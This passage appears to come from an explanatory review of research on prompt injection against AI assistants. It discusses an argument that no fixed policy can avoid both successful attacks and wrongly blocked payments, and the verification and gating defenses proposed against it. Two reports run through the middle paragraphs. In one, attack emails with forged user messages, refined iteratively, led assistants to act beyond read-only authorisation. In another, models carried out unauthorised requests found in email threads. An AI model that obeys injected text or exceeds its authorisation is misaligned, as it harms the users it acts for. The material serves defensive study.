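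Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian claim that no fixed policy can avoid both kinds of error. They base this on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what it contains and under what authority it moves. An attacker can make a harmful action look appropriate by lying about any of these.

The proof compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the electricity company really charges a connection fee through a second account. In the other, an attacker invented the fee. The agent must therefore pay with the same probability $p$ in both. The rate of successful attacks is $p$ and the rate of wrongly blocked payments is $1-p$. Better training can change $p$, but it can't make both errors rare because the two rates always add up to 1.

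The same team showed that current agents are vulnerable to this kind of deception. They had a language model write emails to an assistant whose user had authorised it only to read messages, then revise each email up to 14 times based on how the assistant responded. They ran this process three times for each of 150 scenarios. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, at least one run succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The best emails also worked on other models without further changes, and succeeded 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4.

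Many of the successful emails contained a forged message from the user, which the assistant accepted as genuine. This weakens the case that failure is unavoidable, because software can keep a record of what the user actually said. ROPE would not accept a quotation in an email as the user's request. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof doesn't establish that indistinguishable situations will always exist. That depends on what the agent can verify. If verification leaves only 10% of genuine requests indistinguishable from 10% of attacks, the two error rates could add up to as little as 0.10. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that attackers can keep inventing new contexts, while each verification method covers only some of them.

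Other experiments in the same paper suggest that clearer limits can help even without verification. In one, an email thread contained one request the user had authorised and one they hadn't. GPT-5.4 carried out the unauthorised request in 34% of cases, and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user explicitly said that external messages needed approval, the rates fell to zero and 12%. These emails weren't attacks, so the improvement may not hold against someone trying to get round the limit.

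Shilov and colleagues take a narrower position. They present their gates as a way to enforce a boundary when outside text is only data, and leave other mechanisms to determine what the user has authorised. That division is reasonable for a web page the assistant only has to summarise, but it doesn't resolve the case of the electricity bill, where the assistant must act on the document. The company could ask the employee to confirm any new account before payment, which would give the assistant evidence that isn't in the bill. But the employee may not know the right account either, and people who have to approve every payment may stop checking them.
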